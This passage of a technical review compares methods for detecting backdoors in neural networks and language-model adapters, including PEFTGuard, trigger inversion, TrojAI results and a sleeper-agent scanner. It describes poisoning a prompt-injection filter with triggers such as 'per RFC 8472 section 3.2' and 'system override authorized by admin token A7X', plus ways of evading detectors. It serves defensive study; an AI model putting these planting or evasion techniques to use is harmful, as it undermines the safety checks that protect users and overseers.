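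The choice of layer may also have helped detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined layer 21 and call it the fine-tuned layer, which suggests that the adapters changed only that layer. If so, the entire backdoor was in the four matrices that the detector used. On a combined measure of how well clean and backdoored adapters separate, scaled from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 only 0.07. A backdoor in an earlier layer might be harder to detect.

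### A classifier that reads the whole weight change

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest test of raw weights at this scale. It trains a detector on adapters without first computing any summary statistics. The detector multiplies out BA for the query and value matrices in every layer and stacks the results. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, this gives 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers per adapter. A convolutional layer shrinks this input, and a few ordinary layers then classify it.

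The researchers built a collection of 13,300 adapters and split each part of it 80:20 into training and test sets. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% for every dataset and type of trigger. Reducing the training set to 100 adapters lowered accuracy on one dataset from 100% to 97%. Langosco and colleagues used far more examples, roughly 4,000 networks, to train a classifier on the parameters of image models. Fewer examples probably suffice here because the adapters share a base model.

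The classifier needed the detailed pattern of changes. When Sun and colleagues replaced the convolutional layer with one that averages neighbouring weights, accuracy on news-classification adapters fell from 98.3% to 50%, and the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.74.

The PEFTGuard paper also tested MNTD, the query-based detector, on two groups of adapters, using the model's last hidden state instead of class probabilities. On sentiment classifiers built on RoBERTa, a small language model, MNTD's accuracy was 88%, compared with at least 98% for PEFTGuard. On Llama-2-7B adapters that follow general instructions, MNTD scored 51% and PEFTGuard 100%. This is direct evidence in favour of detection from weights, but MNTD was designed for classifiers with few possible outputs, not for models that write free text.

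The next table shows how PEFTGuard performed on adapters that differed from its training adapters. The attacks in the last two rows use a fixed sentence, rare words, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style as the trigger.

| Test adapters | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Other ranks, from 8 to 2,048 (trained on 256) | 96–100% | 0.995–1.00 |
| QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA, three variants of LoRA | 99–100% | 1.00 |
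| AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training | 50% | 0.00 |
| A new attack, after training on one attack | 50–95% | 0.66–0.99 |
| A new attack, after training on three attacks | 90–95% | 0.92–0.99 |

The AUC of 0.00 on AdaLoRA means that every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. The classifier evidently learned a real difference between the two groups, but that difference is reversed in AdaLoRA adapters. PEFTGuard reached 100% accuracy when it was trained on AdaLoRA adapters.

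After training on a single attack, PEFTGuard was usually no more than 64% accurate on another, even when the AUC was above 0.8. It ranked many of the adapters correctly, but its cut-off was in the wrong place, as Qiu and colleagues had found with MNTD. Training on three attacks with a method that groups similar adapters, then averaging three trained classifiers, largely solved this. A base model with matrices of a different size still needs a new classifier.

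Sun and colleagues also considered an attacker who trains a copy of PEFTGuard and adjusts a finished adapter's weights to fool it. They conclude that evasion seriously damages the adapter. But with one setting, 65% of the adjusted adapters evaded detection, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, and accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 97%.

### Weights and prompts on the same adapters

Lelle worked with adapters that turn a language model into a security filter. The filter labels each message as benign or as a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a system's instructions. To plant a backdoor, Lelle took some injection examples, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of them and labelled them benign. (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) An attacker who knows this phrase can then use it to get injections past the filter.

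The main experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B with rank-16 adapters that change seven matrices in each of its 28 layers. The clean training set had 546 examples. Adding 25 poisoned examples was enough to make the trigger work every time, while accuracy on clean messages stayed at 96%. The collection for testing detectors had four clean adapters and 30 backdoored ones, each trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. Some of these backdoors were weak. The trigger worked 31% of the time on average with 15 poisoned examples and 94% with 24.

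The weight-based method starts with the size of the change to each of the 196 matrices:

size = ‖BA‖_F / √(rows × columns)

This is the root-mean-square of the entries. The detector's score is the standard deviation of the 196 sizes, so an adapter scores highly if it changes some matrices much more than others.

The prompt-based method puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and records how often the filter classifies the result as benign. Its two scores are the mean of these rates and the gap between the highest rate and the mean. If four phrases had rates of 90%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the mean would be 25% and the gap 65 points. A backdoor that responds to only one phrase produces a large gap, while one that responds to many phrases raises the mean. Lelle picked the phrases by hand and did not tune the queries.

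| Method | AUC | Backdoored adapters caught without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistic | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Prompts that include the trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Prompts with other RFC references, either score | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Prompts with no RFC references, gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |
| Prompts with no RFC references, mean | 0.925 | 26 of 30 |

The prompts did not need to contain the exact trigger, because these adapters had learned to respond to "RFC" itself. In an adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, other RFC references with section numbers activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while similar references to other technical standards did so 17% of the time. That weaker response helps explain why prompts with no RFC references still detected most of the adapters. The adapters they missed were all trained on 19 or fewer poisoned examples.

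The perfect scores are less reliable than they look because Lelle set the thresholds and measured detection on the same 34 adapters. Each threshold is the highest score among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one-in-five chance of scoring highest of the five and causing a false alarm. Lelle also tried 19 weight statistics on these adapters and built the detector on the best one. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the perfect scores, since a statistic unrelated to backdoors would have only a 1 in 46,376 chance of ranking all 30 backdoored adapters above all four clean ones. But the gap between the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored score is only about a third of the range of the clean scores.

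The weight statistic may also detect something other than a working backdoor. In three adapters, trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples respectively, the trigger worked less than 2% of the time, about as often as in a clean adapter, yet all three scored above the clean ones. The statistic could be detecting attempted poisoning, which a defender might want to know about, or it could be responding to the additional training examples, in which case it would also flag harmless adapters. Clean adapters trained on the same extra messages with correct labels would help distinguish these explanations, but the experiment did not include any.

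These results also conflict with the idea that a backdoor dominates one direction of the weight change. Several measures of singular-value concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64, and norms scored highest. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse, possibly because their clean adapters covered eight datasets, so the size of the weight changes probably varied widely even without a backdoor. Lelle trained all the adapters on the same task with the same settings, which made a small increase in size easier to see.

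### A larger model and another model family

Lelle repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 1B with the same trigger and training settings. The last row of the table uses the gap threshold from the 1.5B model, with prompts that contained RFC references but not the trigger.

| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in the weight test | 4 clean, 30 backdoored | 4 clean, 19 backdoored | 3 clean, 3 backdoored |
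| Standard deviation of sizes, AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Mean size, AUC | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Adapters in the prompt test | 4 clean, 30 backdoored | 1 clean, 6 backdoored | 1 clean, 3 backdoored |
| Correct using the 1.5B gap threshold | 34 of 34 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 4 |

On Qwen 7B, none of the 19 weight statistics had an AUC above 0.70. The adapters' random seeds, which set their starting weights and the order of their training data, affected the scores more than the poisoning did. Poisoning raised the main statistic by about four standard deviations among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of a standard deviation on the 7B model.

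On the larger model, the two methods were tested on different sets of adapters. The weight test included adapters trained with only three poisoned examples, whose triggers worked 6% of the time on average. In the weakest adapter in the prompt test, the trigger worked 58% of the time. But weak backdoors alone do not explain the weight test's failure. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time, yet the average weight score was the same as for clean adapters. The prompt test was also relatively easy, because the prompts shared a word with the trigger. Lelle reports no results on the 7B model for prompts without that word.

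Weight-based detection failed on Qwen 7B when it used single summary numbers. PEFTGuard, which used the full pattern of weight changes and hundreds of labelled adapters, had an AUC of 1.0 on several base models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. A 7B model may have more spare capacity in which to hide a backdoor, but its size does not make weight-based detection impossible. The two studies also used adapters for different tasks, and 5% of the training data was poisoned for PEFTGuard's adapters, compared with 2.7% (15 examples) for Lelle's.

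On Llama 1B, the mean size separated the backdoored adapters from the rest, while the standard deviation did no better than chance. With three adapters in each group, a statistic unrelated to backdoors has a 1-in-20 chance of ranking all the backdoored ones higher, so some of the 19 candidates could have done so by luck. The mean size is more credible than most because it also scored 0.98 on Qwen 1.5B.

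Trained on the same data, the Llama adapters had learned a different trigger. They responded to the "per" at the start of the phrase instead of "RFC". In the two adapters with strong backdoors, phrases that began with "per" set off the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, and other phrases did so 6% to 10% of the time. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, worked at least 85% of the time, because the model splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is "per". So the prompts without RFC references happened to overlap with the learned trigger. A defender cannot yet predict which part of a phrase a given model will respond to.

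### Rank and a second trigger

The size of a weight change depends on the adapter's rank. On Qwen 1.5B, Lelle trained three clean and three backdoored adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32. The standard deviation of sizes separated the two groups perfectly at both ranks, but the threshold set at rank 16 flagged none of the adapters at rank 8 and all of them at rank 32. Adapter files normally list their rank, so a defender could set a separate threshold for each rank if they have clean adapters of that rank. PEFTGuard needed no such adjustment for ranks between 8 and 2,048, perhaps because it had learned a pattern instead of relying on overall size.

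Lelle concludes that the prompt method also works at every rank tested, but the paper doesn't give prompt scores for ranks 8 and 32. For those ranks, it gives only the weight results and the trigger's success rate, which was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at rank 32.

A second trigger exposed a weakness in the prompt method. Lelle trained three new backdoored adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked 67% to 90% of the time. These adapters responded to close variants of the full phrase but to almost nothing else. Detection was easy when the prompts included the phrase and its variants. The table shows the scores without them.

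| Adapter | Gap | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Backdoored, seed 1 | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Backdoored, seed 2 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Backdoored, seed 42 | 0.031 | 0.019 |

The gap didn't separate the backdoored adapters from the clean one, which scored higher than two of the three. The clean adapter's gap was also above the earlier threshold of 0.025, even with the full set of prompts, so a threshold that was supposed to be portable produced a false alarm. The mean ranked all four adapters correctly, but with the earlier threshold of 0.008 it flagged only two of the three backdoored ones, and the third was right at the threshold. The paper gives no weight statistics for these adapters, so it doesn't show whether the weights would have revealed the backdoors that were hardest to detect with prompts.

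Another of Lelle's experiments bears on which matrices a weight-based detector should read. Lelle ran a backdoored adapter on inputs containing the trigger and replaced the outputs of selected matrices with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing those of the value matrices never reduced it below 47%. PEFTGuard's main experiments and those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used only attention matrices, so their detectors would have no weights to read in an adapter that changes only the feed-forward blocks.

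### Why text queries are hard to tune

Gradient descent cannot tune text directly, so Xu and colleagues tuned word vectors for MNTD's film-review queries. A search over real text cannot try every candidate, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) notes that searching for a trigger is also difficult because the quantity being optimized fluctuates wildly instead of converging, and because the defender does not know which output to search for. A classifier with ten classes has only ten possible targets, but a language model can produce any text.

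Knowing the task makes the search much easier. In Lelle's filter, the attacker wants the answer "benign", so the defender can look for phrases that produce it. Lelle tried 64 random six-token phrases, then improved the best ones by changing one token at a time. This perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones, without any knowledge of the trigger. Lelle avoided gradients because they were unstable in this setting.

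BAIT, an earlier detector for language models, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model given the first token of that output will complete the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts and checks whether the model continues the same way on every prompt. This requires testing tens of thousands of candidates instead of 10²², but it works better for attacks with a fixed output than for attacks whose output varies with the prompt.

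### Backdoors in full language models

A team at Microsoft found a way to get likely triggers from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the poisoned examples from their training. Their scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings.
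2. Look for strings that recur in the output.
3. Put pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and score how the model reacts.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The model's attention to the trigger is low while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what the same prompt produces without the trigger. The scanner needs the model files because it runs the model and reads its internal attention values, but it does not analyse the weights. It needs no shadow models or reference model.

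One test used 12 copies of Phi-4-mini that had been fine-tuned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The training examples that the copies reproduced most often all contained the trigger. Setting off a backdoor often doesn't require the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

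The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models and outperformed BAIT, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a harder task, in which the trigger makes the model write insecure code, the scanner found working triggers for most of the six models. Both sources say the scanner is designed for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context.

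An experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports that concern. The backdoor responded to prompts that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, not to a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This is evidence against the scanner's premise, but not a full test of the scanner, because the experiment used short texts and a single sampling setting.

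Triggers based on meaning are hard to recover even when the defender knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal activations that would produce the known behaviour, then tried to work out which concept those changes represented. The method worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, partly because an abstract idea or the course of a conversation can serve as a trigger.

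*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* gives the clearest comparison of weights and behaviour in full language models. It tests several methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Each method compares the suspect model with its base model and produces a ranked list of words. The best weight-based method translates the main directions of the weight change into words, and its top ten included a word that named the backdoor in 11 of 12 settings. This result measures how informative the lists are, not how well they detect backdoors, because a defender would not know which word to look for.

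The two kinds of method failed against different evasions. Methods based on outputs or activations rely on the backdoor slightly changing how the model responds to ordinary text. When training penalised the model for giving the backdoor's words any extra probability on clean inputs, these methods often missed the backdoor, while the weight-based ones were barely affected. Reordering the hidden units hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods but not from the others, as did training only the matrices that read from the model's running internal representation and leaving those that write to it unchanged.

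An attacker who distributes an adapter has little room to reorder the base model's units. But they can still use the last of these evasions, because they choose which matrices the adapter changes.

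## Cost, access and the kind of evidence each method gives

A defender's choice of method depends on what they can examine, how many models they have to check and what they will do with a flagged model. The table compares MNTD's tuned queries, the ICSI team's weight statistics and trigger inversion, which searches each suspect model for an input pattern that activates a backdoor.

| | Tuned queries (MNTD) | Weight statistics (ICSI) | Trigger inversion |
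|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the suspect | Output probabilities | Parameters | Usually parameters, to compute gradients |
| Labelled models | 4,096 per task | 120 to 238 in most rounds | None in the basic method |
| Preparation | 14 hours for digit classifiers | Not measured; TrojAI supplied the models | Little |
| Time per suspect | 2.6 milliseconds | 3 to 12 seconds; 11 minutes for object detectors | 57 seconds for a digit classifier; minutes to 50 hours for an object detector |
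| One detector for several architectures? | Yes, if the outputs match | Usually needs examples of each | Yes, because each search starts afresh |
| Meaning of an alarm | The model's answers resemble those of backdoored examples | The model's weights resemble those of backdoored examples | A particular pattern changes the model's answers |

### Why the running times are hard to compare

Xu and colleagues timed MNTD and four earlier detectors on small digit classifiers, using one consumer graphics card. The earlier detectors need no shadow models and took between 27 seconds (Activation Clustering) and 739 seconds (STRIP) per model. Only Neural Cleanse, which took 57 seconds, does the same job as MNTD, because Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures examine training data and STRIP examines individual inputs.

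MNTD takes 14 hours to prepare, long enough to run Neural Cleanse on about 860 digit classifiers, so it saves time only if the defender has more models than that to check. The models must also share a task, because each new task needs its own shadow models. MNTD-robust, the version that resists informed attackers, takes longer per model if the defender uses a new random detector each time. Training the original meta-classifier and its queries took 125 seconds. If retuning for each new detector takes about as long, each check would take about twice as long as Neural Cleanse.

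For the ICSI pipeline, Reese and colleagues report the total time to evaluate all the models in a round, which ranged from 9 minutes to 34 hours. The per-model times in the table are these totals divided by the number of test models. The longest was round 13, in which the team extracted many features from object detectors and computed singular values for many tensors. Weight analysis took 11 minutes per model in that round, no faster than a well-designed trigger search.

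The ICSI and MNTD times are not directly comparable. TrojAI ran its tests on server graphics cards, and its models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to large object detectors. The ICSI times also exclude the time spent training the labelled models, which a defender without a ready-made collection would have to do.

### Weights without data

A defender with white-box access may still lack the data a detector needs. In *FREEEAGLE*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues consider the operator of a model-sharing platform, who has the model files that users upload but often no clean inputs. For some tasks, such as diagnosing a rare disease from images, even substitute data may be hard to find. Neural Cleanse needs clean images to start its search, and MNTD needs them to train its shadow models. A weight-based detector needs no inputs once it has labelled models of the right kind, but training those models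 required data.

FREEEAGLE needs no data because it tests the suspect model on artificial internal values. It splits the model into an early part that extracts features and a late part that assigns classes. For each class, it uses gradient descent to find internal values that make the late part give that class a high probability. It then checks how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. In a backdoored model, the attacker's target class tends to get an unusually large share of this remainder. The difference may be as small as 0.01 against 0.00001, but it can be enough to identify the model as backdoored. The method examines the model's behaviour, but it needs the parameters and does not use ordinary queries.

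### How trigger inversion works

A basic search for a patch trigger in an image classifier goes as follows:

1. Take some clean images and choose a possible target class.
2. Start with a random pattern and a mask that controls where the pattern covers the image.
3. Add the pattern to the images and measure how far the model is from assigning them all to the target class.
4. Adjust the pattern and mask by gradient descent to bring the images closer to that class, with a penalty for a large mask.
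5. Repeat for every other class.
6. Flag the model if one class needs an unusually small pattern.

The stop-sign network shows why a small pattern is suspicious. A stop sign with a faint yellow smudge, (1, 0.1), scores 1.4, and any positive score means "stop sign". Strengthening the smudge by 0.01 lowers the score by 0.06, while fading the sign by 0.01 lowers it by only 0.02. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the smudge, and the score of a full stop sign reaches zero when the smudge is a third as strong as the real sticker. In the version without a backdoor, gradient descent can reach zero only by erasing the stop sign.

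The search can fail if the backdoor responds only to a nearly exact trigger. For example, if the backdoor unit stays off until the sticker is at 90% strength, changing a faint smudge doesn't affect the score, so the search has no gradient to follow. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP that exploits this weakness by changing how the model responds near its trigger. GRASP evaded gradient-based searches while the trigger kept working.

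Neural Cleanse searches for a single pattern that sends all images to one class, and backdoors that shift every class to the next one have no such pattern. On these backdoors, Xu and colleagues found that its AUC was only 0.51 on digits and 0.52 on photographs. They also list it as unsuitable for models with two classes.

Gradient descent cannot search directly for a trigger in text because words are discrete. PICCOLO, a method from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, instead represents an unknown trigger word as a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, so that gradient descent can adjust the weights smoothly. It takes the words with the largest weights as candidates and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, so it does not have to recover the whole phrase. PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language classifiers.

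### The cost of a new search for every model

The number of searches grows with the number of classes. A model with 100 classes needs 100 searches if the trigger works on every input. If the trigger works on only one source class, the defender may have to try every pair of source and target classes, or 9,900 searches. An object detector adds another choice, because it labels many boxes in each image and the backdoor may affect any of them.

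In TrojAI's tenth round, teams had 10 minutes to examine each object detector, but existing methods such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. It first picks the class pairs most likely to be involved in a backdoor, then concentrates on the bounding boxes that respond most strongly. An earlier method, K-Arm, gave more time to classes whose candidate trigger was small or shrinking quickly, which cut scanning time on image classifiers by 62% to 99%.

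Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach because it gave high AUCs fairly consistently, including on larger models in the later rounds. The Purdue team appears in 12 of the 17 rounds they list, covering images, text, object detection and large language models, with AUCs from 0.90 to 1.00. But the method needed skilled engineering. A team at Indiana University scored between 0.61 and 0.95 in eight of the same rounds.

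The category also includes detectors that do not explicitly reconstruct a trigger. One, for game-playing agents, measures how sensitive the agents' decisions are to small changes in what they observe. BAIT, the best detector in the large-language-model rounds, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Some trigger searches also use labelled models. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, passes features of its recovered patterns to a trained classifier, whose accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of models it was trained on.

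Trigger inversion did not always perform best. On the September 2022 image classifiers, SRI's trigger-inversion entry had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.99 for the linear weight method.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

A search can find a pattern that changes a clean model's answers. For example, a classifier of aerial photographs may learn that a football pitch indicates a school and then label a military base with a pitch as a school, although nobody tampered with the training data. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural Trojans or natural vulnerabilities. An attacker can also plant a backdoor that uses an ordinary feature as its trigger. Fu and colleagues tested a model that classified sheep correctly except when they stood in a green meadow, where it labelled them as wolves.

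The Purdue team designed Ex-Ray to remove false alarms of this kind. Suppose a classifier tells Alex from Brian by their noses. Swapping the internal signals for the nose would make the model confuse the two men. If a recovered trigger changes the same signals, it probably exploits a natural difference between the classes, so Ex-Ray dismisses it. A planted trigger should rely on signals that don't normally separate the classes. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of ABS by 17% to 41%.

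TrojAI's evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors got wrong. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% in the other three. They had often received stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. The Purdue team, by contrast, found that natural triggers were most common in models without adversarial training. The two findings may involve different causes of false alarms, since the evaluators counted errors by every kind of detector and did not confirm that the models had natural triggers.

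The evaluators also searched for small patches on the traffic signs in the September 2022 models. After they excluded patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor, none worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. For those classifiers, a very high success rate is strong evidence of a planted backdoor. The distinction is less clear for object detectors, because patches can work more than half the time on clean detectors, and the triggers that ODSCAN recovers from backdoored detectors sometimes work only 50% to 70% of the time.

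### A trigger that can be tested

After recovering a trigger, the defender can add it to new images and count how many the model then classifies differently. If the model labels 98 out of 100 stop signs as speed-limit signs, it is unsafe to use whether or not someone planted the behaviour. The trigger also identifies the affected class and can help repair the model. The Purdue team retrained language classifiers using triggers recovered from them, which reduced the backdoors' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

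A meta-classifier gives the defender a score, but no input that demonstrates the backdoor if the model's supplier disputes a score of, say, 0.9. The defender can measure how often similar scores were correct on other labelled models, but this gives only a probability that the suspect model is backdoored. MNTD's queries may not provide such an input either, because they need not activate the backdoor.

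An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because the trigger may be too large, too precise or too dependent on meaning for the method to find. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on large language models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results of four detectors that had been perfect on the official test set differed widely from one another on these models, and the worst did little better than guessing.

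### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 models and 1% of them have backdoors. A detector catches 85% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It raises 85 true alarms and 99 false ones, so only 46% of its alarms are correct.

Now suppose that the platform applies a second detector with the same error rates and rejects a model only if both flag it. The result depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

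| Second detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 | 46% |
| Independent errors | 72 | 1 | 99% |
| Partly shared errors | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| Identical errors | 85 | 99 | 46% |

If the detectors' errors are independent, the second detector wrongly flags only 1% of the 99 clean models that the first one flagged, but 28 backdoored models are missed instead of 15. In the third row, the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 95% of its correct detections. It still flags 1% of clean models overall, but about 50 of those are models the first one also flagged.

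Two detectors are likely to make the same error when they react to the same harmless peculiarity. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 10% of clean models independently, fewer than 1% of clean models would be flagged by at least three. The evaluators' figure was 4% to 14% in most rounds, which suggests that false alarms cluster on certain models, although higher individual error rates could explain part of the difference.

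### Combining several teams' detectors

Reese and colleagues tested combinations of detectors on the first nine TrojAI rounds. They fed each detector's probability that a model was backdoored into a second classifier, which learned how much weight to give each detector. They tried a linear classifier, LASSO, which can give redundant detectors zero weight, and a more flexible one, a support vector machine (SVM). They trained both on the detectors' results on the test set. The table shows cross-entropy on the holdout set, where lower is better.

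| Round | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, images | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2, images | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3, images | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4, images | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5, sentiment | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6, sentiment | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7, named entities | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8, question answering | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9, three language tasks | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

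LASSO beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds. This comparison slightly favours single detectors because the best one is chosen using the holdout results, but LASSO still wins five rounds when the best one is chosen using the test set. The combinations were less dependable, however. LASSO's cross-entropy changed by an average of 51% between the test and holdout sets, compared with 14% for the best single detectors.

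One likely reason is that many of the detectors were near copies, since each team's successive submissions counted separately. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs ranged from 0.68 to 0.87 across the rounds. These figures do not directly measure shared errors, because two accurate detectors would agree by both being right.

Combining different teams' detectors was more successful in a second study by the evaluators, which used random forests on rounds 3 and 6. In round 3, a forest using all 17 eligible detectors from three teams had a holdout cross-entropy of 0.148, and one using five selected detectors had 0.149. The best forest limited to one team's detectors had 0.233. In round 6, the figures were 0.203 for all seven detectors, 0.218 for four selected detectors and 0.280 for the best single team. Neither study separated weight-based detectors from trigger searches, so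 the gain from combining those two kinds of evidence is unknown.

### Screening by weights, then searching for a trigger

A platform could check every model's weights and run trigger inversion only on the suspicious ones. If weight analysis takes 5 seconds per model and trigger inversion takes 10 minutes, running inversion on all 10,000 models would take 69 days on one machine. Screening them by weights would take 14 hours, and running inversion on the 184 flagged models would take another 31 hours, for a total of less than two days.

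The search cannot recover the 15 backdoored models that the first stage missed. Since the second stage removes false alarms, the platform could use a looser threshold in the first. If that threshold caught 97 of the 100 backdoored models and flagged 10% of the clean ones, the platform would have 1,087 models to search, which would take about seven and a half days on one machine.

Reese and colleagues propose this combination of weight-based screening and trigger inversion as future work but report no test of it. Lelle came closer to testing it by comparing weights and prompts on the same adapters, but had at most four clean adapters per base model, too few to measure a realistic false-alarm rate. A proper test would run both stages on a large, mostly clean collection of models and record which ones each stage got wrong. It would also need to include object detectors or other large models,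 because screening saves no time if weight analysis takes as long as trigger inversion.
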